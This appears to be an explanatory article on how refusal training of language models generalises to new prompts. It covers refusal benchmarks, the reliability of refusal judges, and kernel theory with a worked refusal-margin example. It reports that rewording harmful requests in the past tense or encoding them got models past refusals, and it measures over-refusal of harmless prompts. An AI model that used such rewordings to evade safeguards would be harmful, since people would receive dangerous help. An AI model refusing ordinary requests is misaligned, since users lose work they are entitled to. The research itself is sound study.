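# How trained refusal and safety behaviours generalise to unseen prompts

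## What refusal training is and what counts as an unseen prompt

Refusal training is any fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training the same network further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions.

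Refusal training includes only a small fraction of the harmful requests that users might type. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that nobody can put every rewording of every harmful request into the training set, so the method depends on generalisation from a few examples of each kind of harm. An unseen prompt is one that was not in the safety training data. Can we predict from the training pairs which unseen prompts the model will refuse?

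### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method of refusal training is imitation. A person, or often another model, writes refusals to a list of harmful requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give "Research ways to make counterfeit money" as a typical request in this data. In the standard format, the paired response declines in a stock phrase and then explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties.

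A model needs surprisingly few such pairs to become safer. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) took 2,000 hostile questions from a public collection and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred pairs, about 3% of the mix, made Meta's LLaMA model substantially safer.

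Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. For a harmful request, the better response is usually a refusal, and training raises its probability relative to the other. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe direct preference optimisation (DPO) as treating the choice between the two responses as a classification problem.

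In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward can reflect more than whether the model refused or answered. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which the company applied to GPT-5, penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, so a partial answer can score well. Developers commonly combine methods. Most of the eight models in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main test had been trained with both imitation and RLHF.

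### From logits to the refusal margin

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability, and the log-probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

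$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. Imitation training minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the training pairs.

The gradient of a quantity is the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. All prompts share the same weights, so a step taken for one prompt also changes the output on others, which produces both wanted and unwanted generalisation.

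Many experiments, including those of Bianchi and colleagues, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only an added correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, it trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

The refusal margin condenses the model's inclination on one prompt into one number. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define it as

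$$m_\theta(x) = \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x).$$

A positive margin means that the refusal is more likely than the compliant answer. At a margin of 3, for example, the refusal is about 20 times as likely. The margin can also change before the replies do. If training moves it from −12 to −4, the compliant answer is still more than 50 times as likely as the refusal, but the prompt is much closer to the boundary.

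A weakness of the definition is that it compares two particular strings. A model can refuse in many wordings, and each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a ten-word refusal has a built-in advantage over a page of instructions. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) identifies this length bias in summed refusal probabilities and corrects it by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. Other researchers score only the opening of the reply. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds that the first token is a typical refusal word. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of the opening "I can't", which covers about 88% of refusals by a small Llama model. That log-probability predicts refusal only moderately well, ranking a refused prompt above an answered one about 76% of the time.

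### Unseen prompts, from near to far

Some unseen prompts are simply held out, meaning they are new but have the same source and form as the training prompts. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on past-tense versions of 50 others. Out-of-distribution prompts differ from the training data in some systematic way, and they can be roughly ordered by how different they look to a human reader.

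The unseen prompts most similar to the training prompts cover the same topic in new words, such as "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" instead of a direct request for the recipe. This group also includes prompts that use slang, misspellings or appeals to authority.

A prompt is further from the training data if it belongs to a harm category that the data did not cover. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics and found uneven coverage, with nearly three times as many prompts about fraud or sexual content as about self-harm. These were mostly test sets, but a model trained on data with similar gaps would have to generalise to whole topics it had not seen.

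A prompt can be unseen because it uses a new language or format. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests in English and Somali, and Xie and colleagues also encode requests in Morse code and simple ciphers.

A new kind of task is an even larger change, since the output also takes a different form. Refusal data consists largely of single questions with single replies, but users also ask models to label texts, play characters or operate software. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gives some support for treating a new task as a larger change than a rewording. In its regression on refusals of harmless prompts, the choice of model mattered most, the task had a strong effect, and paraphrasing had a weaker one.

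This ordering reflects human judgement, and the distance between prompts can be different for a network. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests, and a single past-tense rewording raised that to 57%. Xie and colleagues found that translation into any of five languages, including Malayalam and Tamil, changed GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers by at most four percentage points. The change of tense therefore appears to have affected GPT-4o more than the change of language, although the two studies used different prompts and judges.

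Seemingly harmful prompts do not fit on this scale, because the developer wants the model to answer them, while for all the other kinds of prompt the developer wants the refusal to carry over. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with "kill a person". The wording is nearly identical, but the model should answer the first and refuse the second.

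### Why one error rate is not enough

A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Either failure rate alone is easy to bring to zero, by refusing everything or by answering everything.

In the experiment on past-tense requests, fine-tuning that reduced harmful answers also increased refusals of harmless requests. Before this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 74% of the harmful requests at least once in 20 past-tense attempts, and it refused 3% of borderline harmless requests. When refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, these figures were 24% and 6%. At 5% refusals, harmful answers fell to zero and over-refusal rose to 22%. At 30%, over-refusal reached 61%, while harmful answers could fall no further. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was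 0.89.

Models that refuse harmful prompts at similar rates can differ widely in how many harmless prompts they answer. Kim and Kim trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests. One copy's training responses had a refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and the other's had only the explanation. Both models answered 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, so AdvBench alone would not have distinguished them. On a second harmful set, the model trained with refusal sentences answered 2% and the explanation-only model answered 6%. On the harmless prompts of XSTest, they answered 39% and 71% respectively.

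Combining over-refusal and harmful compliance into one score can hide which error a model makes. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) weights the over-refusal rate by 250/450 and the harmful-compliance rate by 200/450, to match the numbers of harmless and harmful prompts in XSTest. A model that refuses 40% of harmless prompts and answers no harmful ones scores 0.22, the same as a model that refuses no harmless prompts and answers half of the harmful ones, though most developers would prefer one to the other.

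### What the benchmarks cover

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful contrasts, most of which differ from a harmless prompt by only a few words. The prompts are short English questions written by hand, and the replies were also labelled by hand, with a separate category for partial refusals. According to Cui and colleagues, by 2024 Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the harmless prompts properly, so a good score shows little about how a model handles harder cases.

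OR-Bench was built on a larger scale but with less care. Cui and colleagues had one model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, to which they added 600 harmful ones to detect models that answer everything. In a comparison with expert labels, the three models judged 16% of the harmful prompts safe, and Cui and colleagues estimate that nearly 2% of the collection is mislabelled as a result. They also selected a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Refusal rates on this subset are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

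SORRY-Bench includes only harmful requests, with ten for each of its 44 topics and 20 altered versions of every request. Developers have different policies on some topics, such as legal advice, so answering those requests is not clearly an error. Some of the altered versions are encoded, and most models could not understand these and replied with nonsense, which counts as refusal. Their rate of harmful answers fell by 15 to 68 percentage points, but this drop is not evidence that refusal training generalises to a new format.

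Chance also affects the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, so a single run is not enough to establish a difference of a few points.

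### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The simplest way to identify refusals is with a keyword filter. The one in *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting refusals from deliberate removal, searches the first 150 characters of a reply for 23 phrases such as "I cannot". Such filters count some replies as refusals when they aren't, and miss some real refusals. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, the reply opened with condolences, and the filter counted it as a refusal because it contained "I'm sorry". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared a phrase filter with human labels on 50 replies and found that the filter caught only 36% of the refusals.

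Cui and colleagues report a smaller gap, with keyword matching and GPT-4's verdicts differing by 1 to 2% on two models. The gap probably varies because models phrase refusals differently. A keyword filter does well on a model that always declines in the same sentence, as GPT-4 nearly did in 2023, and badly on one that varies its wording. This makes training methods harder to compare, because a new method may change how a model refuses as well as when.

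A response can open with a refusal and still comply. When asked about killing time at the airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities, then listed pleasant ways to pass the time. The same pattern occurs with harmful requests, so Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance whenever it contains material that directly helps with the request, regardless of how it opens. Filters that check only the opening and scores computed from the first few tokens miss this kind of compliance.

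Model judges read the request and the whole reply. Xie and colleagues measured their agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 0.37, GPT-4o scored 0.79, and a small Mistral model fine-tuned on 2,640 human labels scored 0.81. But judges have also had refusal training, and some refuse to judge. In *SomaliBench Eval* this happened on 34 of 800 items, which a person then labelled. A judge's verdict can also depend on the topic of a reply rather than its content. *SARSteer* (2025) checked 500 verdicts on audio-language models and found 46 errors. In 43 of these, the judge had marked a reply unsafe although it was a clear refusal followed by harmless advice.

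The biggest problem for work on unseen prompts is that judges also generalise poorly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are poor at assessing advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at assessing explicit harm such as violence, so an apparent gap between two topics may come from the judge. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom follow a definition of safety that differs from their own. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies to harmful requests, many of which were disguised by an attack, and the judges tested did only slightly better than chance. That result overstates the problem, because the sample included only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out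 the easy refusals. Even so, the choice of judge can change a headline result substantially. For past-tense requests to GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported attack success rates of 88%, 73% and 65% using three different judges.

A theory of generalisation can avoid part of this difficulty by predicting the margin instead of the label. It then has to predict the sign of $m_\theta(x)$ for an unseen prompt $x$, harmful or harmless, from the training pairs and the model before refusal training. Each training step on one prompt shifts the margin on every other prompt by an amount that depends on how similar the network's responses to the two prompts are. A kernel is the function that measures this similarity.

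## How very wide networks extend training examples to new inputs

In an ordinary network, the kernel changes at every training step, so knowing it at one step isn't enough to predict the result of training exactly. These changes shrink towards zero as the network's width, the number of units in each layer, grows towards infinity. In this limit, a network with random weights behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. When gradient descent trains the network, a fixed kernel determines how much each training example changes the output for every other input.

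Both results assume random starting weights, whereas refusal training starts from a pretrained model. A pretrained model has a different kernel, but the algebra is the same and is easiest to follow with random weights.

### A random network becomes a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single output:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,\phi(h_j(x)).$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the weighted sum of inputs that reaches unit $j$, $\phi$ is the activation function (for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and $v_j$ is the weight on the unit's output. All the weights are drawn independently with mean zero. $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and each $v_j$ has variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, which keeps the sum about the same size as $n$ grows.

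For a fixed input $x$, the output is then a sum of $n$ independent random terms, and by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution. For two inputs, the pair of outputs is a sum of $n$ independent random pairs and approaches a joint normal distribution. The same argument works for any finite list of inputs, and a Gaussian process is by definition a random function whose values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. Its mean here is zero, and its kernel is the covariance between outputs:

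$$\kappa(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))].$$

Two inputs that activate the same hidden units get similar outputs.

Radford Neal derived this result for a single hidden layer in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by induction. If the values entering one layer's activation functions follow a Gaussian process with kernel $\kappa^{l-1}$, the next layer again adds up independent terms, so its kernel is

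$$\kappa^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,u')\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\,\kappa^{l-1})}[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')].$$

The recursion starts from the inner product of the two inputs. A computer can therefore find the kernel of an infinitely wide deep network, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel, by applying one function repeatedly, without sampling any weights.

A Gaussian process makes predictions by conditioning on the training examples. Let $m(x)$ be its mean before training and $k$ its kernel. Write $K$ for the table of kernel values among the training inputs, $k(x)$ for the list of values between a new input $x$ and each training input, and $y$ for the training targets. After conditioning, the output at $x$ has a normal distribution with

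$$\text{mean} = m(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}(y - m), \qquad \text{variance} = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1}k(x).$$

The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the examples reduce it. The variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on the targets $y$. If the targets have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the same formulas hold with $\sigma^2$ added to each diagonal entry of $K$.

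In experiments on two standard image collections, Lee and colleagues found that as trained networks got wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process. The variance of the Gaussian process also correlated strongly with the trained networks' errors. This is some evidence that the variance can help identify unreliable predictions, although a correlation within one image collection does not show that it would do so for a new kind of input.

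Real networks have finite width, so the size of the error in the infinite-width approximation matters. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, proved that the distance between a finite random network and its Gaussian process is at most a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ over the hidden layers. Making every hidden layer four times as wide therefore halves the bound. The theorem does not specify the constant, and it applies to networks before training.

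### Gradient descent follows a fixed kernel

For training, take the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$, whether or not $x$ is in the training data. Substituting gives

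$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i k_\theta(x,x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i), \qquad k_\theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $k_\theta$ is the tangent kernel. A training example changes the output on $x$ by an amount that depends on the network's remaining error on the example and on how closely the output's gradients at the example and at $x$ align. The equation is exact for a network of any width, but $k_\theta$ depends on the current weights.

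Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved two facts about wide networks. At random initialisation, the tangent kernel approaches a fixed function as the width grows, because it is a sum over very many weights and the randomness averages out. During training, the kernel then stays at that function. Each weight moves by a vanishingly small amount, but so many weights move together that the output still changes by a finite amount. The gradients hardly change, so the network behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

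$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This function is linear in the weights, though it can be highly nonlinear in the input.

With a constant kernel $k$, we can solve the equation. The outputs on the training inputs, written as a list $f_t$, satisfy $df_t/dt = -K(f_t-y)$, so the errors decay as

$$f_t - y = e^{-Kt}(f_0 - y).$$

Putting these errors into the equation for a new input and adding up the changes over all time gives $K^{-1}$, since that is the integral of $e^{-Kt}$ from zero to infinity. Training therefore ends at

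$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}(y - f_0).$$

The formula is called kernel regression. It starts from the network's earlier output on $x$ and adds a weighted sum of the output changes needed to fit the training examples. The factor $K^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between examples, so that near-duplicates do not count twice.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved that the gap between a network and its linear expansion shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ if the learning rate is below a threshold. In experiments, they also found close agreement at finite widths, including in a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer trained on 50,000 images. For a fixed width, the gap grew with the amount of training data. Jacot and colleagues saw the tangent kernel grow visibly over 200 training steps in a network of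 width 500 and stay almost fixed at width 10,000.

The squared loss is a simplification for refusal training. Imitation training maximises log-probability, which sets no finite target for the logits, so they can keep growing. The tangent kernel still determines how each step spreads to other prompts, but the simple formula for the end of training no longer applies. In 2019 experiments, Lee and colleagues also found that the linear expansion could become much less accurate late in training with this kind of loss.

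### How the two kernels differ

The NNGP kernel describes how outputs vary together before training, and the tangent kernel describes how training on one input changes another. They coincide if training adjusts only the last layer. When all layers learn, the tangent kernel has additional terms from the lower layers. In the recursion of Jacot and colleagues,

$$k^{l+1}(x,x') = k^{l}(x,x')\,\dot\kappa^{\,l+1}(x,x') + \kappa^{l+1}(x,x'),$$

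the second term is the last layer's contribution and the first is that of all earlier layers. The factor $\dot\kappa$ is the same expectation as in the NNGP recursion, with the slope of the activation function in place of the function itself.

For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, the formulas give the similarities below, scaled so that an input has similarity 1 to itself.

| Cosine similarity of the two inputs | NNGP kernel | Tangent kernel |
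|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Similarity between inputs falls off faster under the tangent kernel, so training all of this network affects unrelated inputs less than training only its last layer does.

The kernel regression formula has the same form as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with mean $f_0$ and kernel $k$. The trained network has no counterpart to the posterior variance. Given its starting weights, gradient descent yields a single function, with one output for each input. Repeating the training from new random weights does produce a spread of outputs, but its variance is

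$$\kappa(x,x) - 2\,k(x)^\top K^{-1}\kappa(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\,\kappa_{XX}\,K^{-1}k(x),$$

where $\kappa(x)$ and $\kappa_{XX}$ are the NNGP counterparts of $k(x)$ and $K$. The expression mixes two kernels, because the random starting function follows the NNGP kernel while training follows the tangent kernel. It equals a posterior variance only in special cases, such as when the two kernels are multiples of each other. In the 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks of width 8,192 and found that their spread matched this expression and differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior.

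He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, point out that the starting function lacks the variance that corresponds to the lower layers' part of the tangent kernel. They add a fixed random function with that variance to each network before training. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network is then a sample from the posterior, and a group of them gives more cautious predictions than an ordinary group. A single network can still provide the mean. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) reports that, with regularisation (a penalty on the size of the weights or of their changes), training takes the linearised network to the posterior mean for noisy targets.

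### A worked example with refusal margins

The formulas apply directly to the refusal margin. Suppose, in an invented example, that the margin is −2 on every prompt before refusal training, so a compliant answer is about seven times as likely as a refusal. A developer then trains the model towards a margin of +2 on harmful prompt A and −2 on harmless prompt B. Each prompt has similarity 1 to itself, and the similarity between A and B is 0.2.

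Training has to change the margin by 4 on A and by 0 on B. The weights on the two examples are

$$K^{-1}(y-f_0) = \frac{1}{0.96}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.2\\ -0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.17\\-0.83\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on A alone would raise the margin on B, which should stay where it was. B's weight of −0.83 cancels that increase.

For a rewording of A with similarities 0.9 to A and 0.2 to B, the predicted margin is

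$$-2 + 0.9(4.17) + 0.2(-0.83) = +1.58,$$

and the posterior variance is

$$1 - \frac{0.9^2 + 0.2^2 - 2(0.2)(0.9)(0.2)}{0.96} = 0.19.$$

The same calculation for two other unseen prompts gives these results:

| Unseen prompt | Similarity to A, B | Margin | Variance | Likelier response | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording of A | 0.9, 0.2 | +1.58 | 0.19 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Seemingly harmful prompt | 0.6, 0.5 | +0.08 | 0.49 | Refusal | Answer |
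| Harmful request in an unfamiliar format | 0.1, 0.1 | −1.67 | 0.98 | Answer | Refusal |

The model makes both kinds of error after fitting its two training examples perfectly. The variances indicate how certain each prediction is. Under the Gaussian process, the probability of a positive margin is over 99.9% for the rewording, 55% for the seemingly harmful prompt and 5% for the unfamiliar format. The seemingly harmful prompt is so close to the boundary that mild regularisation, equivalent to a noise variance of 0.1, would lower its margin to −0.09 and make an answer more likely than a refusal.

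Suppose the developer now corrects the over-refusal by adding the seemingly harmful prompt, C, to the training data with a target of −2. The weights on A, B and C become 6.38, 0.85 and −4.26, and C's margin falls to −2 as intended. If the rewording has similarity 0.55 to C, its new margin is

$$-2 + 0.9(6.38) + 0.2(0.85) + 0.55(-4.26) = +1.57.$$

The correction barely reduces refusal of the rewording. C lowers the rewording's margin, but A's weight has risen from 4.17 to 6.38 to keep A at its target, and the two effects nearly cancel. The result depends on the similarity between C and the rewording. If that similarity were 0.7, the rewording's margin would fall to +0.94, and if it were 0.4, the margin would rise to +2.21.

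### What the formula predicts about refusals

Refusals should spread to new prompts according to kernel similarity, whether or not those prompts are harmful. Harmfulness enters the formula only through the training targets. If two prompts have high kernel similarity because they share the word "kill", training the model to refuse one raises the margin on the other. Good generalisation therefore requires either a kernel in which harmful prompts are more similar to each other than to harmless ones, or enough training examples to correct for the overlap.

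On a prompt with no similarity to any training example, the second term of the formula is zero and the model keeps its earlier behaviour. A model that used to comply with harmful requests would still answer them in formats that the safety data missed, while one that already declined them would continue to do so.

Weak similarities can still add up if the training examples are varied. Suppose a developer trains the model on 100 harmful prompts, raising the margin on each from −2 to +2, and each prompt has similarity 0.1 to the request in the unfamiliar format. If the 100 prompts are near-duplicates, with similarity 0.9 to each other, the margin on the unfamiliar request rises only to −1.56. If their similarity to each other is 0.1, it rises to +1.67 and the model refuses. The training would also raise the margin on a harmless prompt with the same similarities, unless harmless training examples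 held it down.

The posterior variance grows as a prompt becomes less similar to the training data. A developer could in principle use it to identify predictions not to trust, but its scale needs calibration. Multiplying the kernel by 9 leaves every predicted margin unchanged but triples every standard deviation. The request in the unfamiliar format would then have a 29% chance of a positive margin instead of 5%. The developer cannot determine the right scale from the margins after training.

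### What training learns first

The eigenvectors of $K$ are patterns of change across the training inputs that the network learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues showed that the error along a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Eigenvalues are large for patterns that change prompts with high kernel similarity together, such as raising the margin on all of them, and small for patterns that separate such prompts.

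XSTest's pair "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" would be a difficult case. Suppose the two prompts have similarity 0.9, both start with a margin of −2, and training should move the first to +2 and leave the second at −2. The required change is the sum of a shared part, which raises both margins by 2, and a difference part, which raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The eigenvalues are 1.9 for the shared part and 0.1 for the difference part, so the model learns to refuse both prompts more often before it learns to tell them apart. With a learning rate of 1, at time 1.6 the harmful prompt's margin is about +0.2 and the harmless one's has risen to −0.4. Bringing both within 0.1 of their targets takes until about time 30. For a pair with similarity 0.2, it would take until about time 4.

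Jacot and colleagues suggested that this ordering is a reason to stop training early, since the components with small eigenvalues are often noise. In the example, however, the small-eigenvalue component is the distinction the developer wants, so stopping early would leave the model close to the boundary on both prompts.

The shared component can dominate. When Jacot and colleagues computed the leading components for 512 images of handwritten digits, the first was almost constant, and its eigenvalue was 42 times that of the second. A network with such a kernel first learns to shift its output by the same amount on every image. The gap depended on how strongly the biases influenced training, so it may be smaller in other networks.

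### Simplicity, rare features and early work in alignment

Because a kernel makes some functions easier to learn than others, researchers can also use it to predict which of several functions that fit the data a network will learn. This is why the theory interested AI alignment researchers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, begins with an agent that learns to fetch a coin, which always lies at the end of a game level. The training data do not show whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. Refusal data can be similarly ambiguous if every prompt in the data with violent wording is also harmful.

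The post treats the kernel as a measure of simplicity that differs from program length. The parity function, which reports whether the input contains an odd number of ones, is a very short program but is hard for a neural network to learn. In the post's small experiment, the eigenvectors were mostly sine waves. The post concludes that the theory says little about alignment so far, because it gives no known way to express a concept such as deception in those terms. It does propose comparing specific inputs, such as checking whether the kernel puts a lion in snow closer to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass. For refusals, the equivalent test would be whether the kernel puts a seemingly harmful prompt closer to the harmful training prompts or to the harmless ones.

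A toy calculation shows why a wide random network may fail to pick out the right concept even when it has a feature for it. Imagine $d$ training examples with labels of +1 or −1 and a huge number of fixed features, each of which is also +1 or −1 on every example. A fraction $p$ of the features match all the labels, and the others are coin flips. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives each feature a weight proportional to its agreement with the labels (matches minus mismatches). A feature's contribution to fitting the labels is its weight times its agreement, so it grows with the square of the agreement. The squared agreement is $d^2$ for a perfect feature and $d$ on average for a coin flip. The total contributions are therefore in the ratio

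$$p\,d^2 : (1-p)\,d \;=\; p\,d : (1-p),$$

and the perfect features do most of the work only if $p$ is greater than about $1/d$.

If one feature in a million is perfect and the rest are coin flips, the network needs about a million examples before the perfect features account for half of its fit. With 2,000 examples, they account for about 0.2%. On new inputs the coin flips cancel out, so the output moves by only about 0.2% of the intended change. A learner that discarded every feature as soon as it mispredicted an example would need only about 20 examples, because each example eliminates half of the remaining coin flips. The wide network needs far more because it averages over many features, most of which are poor. Real features differ from coin flips because similar prompts produce similar values, and pretraining can make useful features far more prominent than they are in a random network.

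Readers of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* objected that a fixed kernel cannot account for feature learning, in which training changes the network's internal representations. One author replied that a theory could predict the right outputs without describing the internal mechanism. Another reader asked why the post had dropped the starting function $f_0$, and was told that it vanishes at infinite width. Only its average over random networks vanishes, since the starting function of an individual wide network is a draw from the NNGP and is generally not zero. The term is essential in refusal training because it contains all of the model's behaviour from before that training.

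### Attention layers need many heads

The basic derivations concern networks built from simple layers, while language models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens by taking the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and turns them into weights that add up to 1. Each token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens.

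*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attention layer with a single head does not become a Gaussian process, however large its width $d$ is. A prompt of 20 tokens has a 20 by 20 table of attention weights at every width, and the table stays random as $d$ grows. All coordinates of the layer's output use the same table, so they remain dependent and the central limit theorem does not apply. If the layer has many heads, each has its own independent table. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, the randomness averages out, and the result is a Gaussian process with computable NNGP and tangent kernels. In a simulation with $d = 1000$, the outputs were clearly not normally distributed with one head but were close to normal with 100 heads.

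Dividing the scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$ also produces a Gaussian process, but with independent random queries and keys, all scores shrink to zero, so every token gets the same weight and attention reduces to plain averaging. Starting with identical query and key matrices avoids this, but Hron and colleagues proved that the resulting layer still cannot reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer, which is possible with the usual $\sqrt{d}$ scaling and many heads.

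*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the infinite-width limit of an attention layer with a fixed number of heads and the usual scaling. Sakai and colleagues doubt that the limit of infinitely many heads describes practical transformers well, because these have between 1 and 128 heads per layer. In the fixed-head limit, the attention scores are normally distributed, and the layer's output is normal given the scores. The output's overall distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which matched simulations at finite width.

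For a transformer with few heads, the exact posterior formulas therefore no longer follow from the random weights alone. The formula for the trained mean, however, holds for any starting function $f_0$, including a pretrained one, as long as the network stays close to its linear expansion during training.

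## Applying the kernel account to a pretrained language model

The infinite-width kernel is a fixed function because it averages over very many independent random weights. Pretraining adjusts all the weights together to fit the same text, so they are no longer independent. The recursions for random networks therefore do not give the kernel of a pretrained model, and researchers compute this kernel from the model's gradients instead.

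The kernel account of refusal training covers only the fine-tuning stage, because pretraining builds the model's internal representations and so does not follow a fixed kernel. The account takes the pretrained network as given and assumes that brief fine-tuning hardly changes which prompts the network represents as similar.

### The kernel at the pretrained weights

The empirical tangent kernel (eNTK) is the tangent kernel of an actual finite network at its current weights. With the refusal margin as the output and $\theta_0$ as the pretrained weights, it is

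$$k_0(x,x') = \nabla_\theta m_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta m_{\theta_0}(x').$$

If this kernel stays constant during refusal training and the loss is the squared error, the kernel regression formula still applies, with the pretrained model's margins $m_0$ and kernel $k_0$ in place of those of a random network. The kernel now depends on what the model has learned. Two requests with no words in common, such as a request and its translation, can have similar gradients if the model processes them through the same features.

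The posterior variance is harder to interpret for a pretrained model. In the wide-network theory, the variance comes from drawing new random weights, but a developer has only one pretrained model. Repeated training runs from that model differ only in the order of the examples and in any newly added weights. A Gaussian process with mean $m_0$ and kernel $k_0$ still gives a variance for every prompt, but the developer would have to check it against actual errors.

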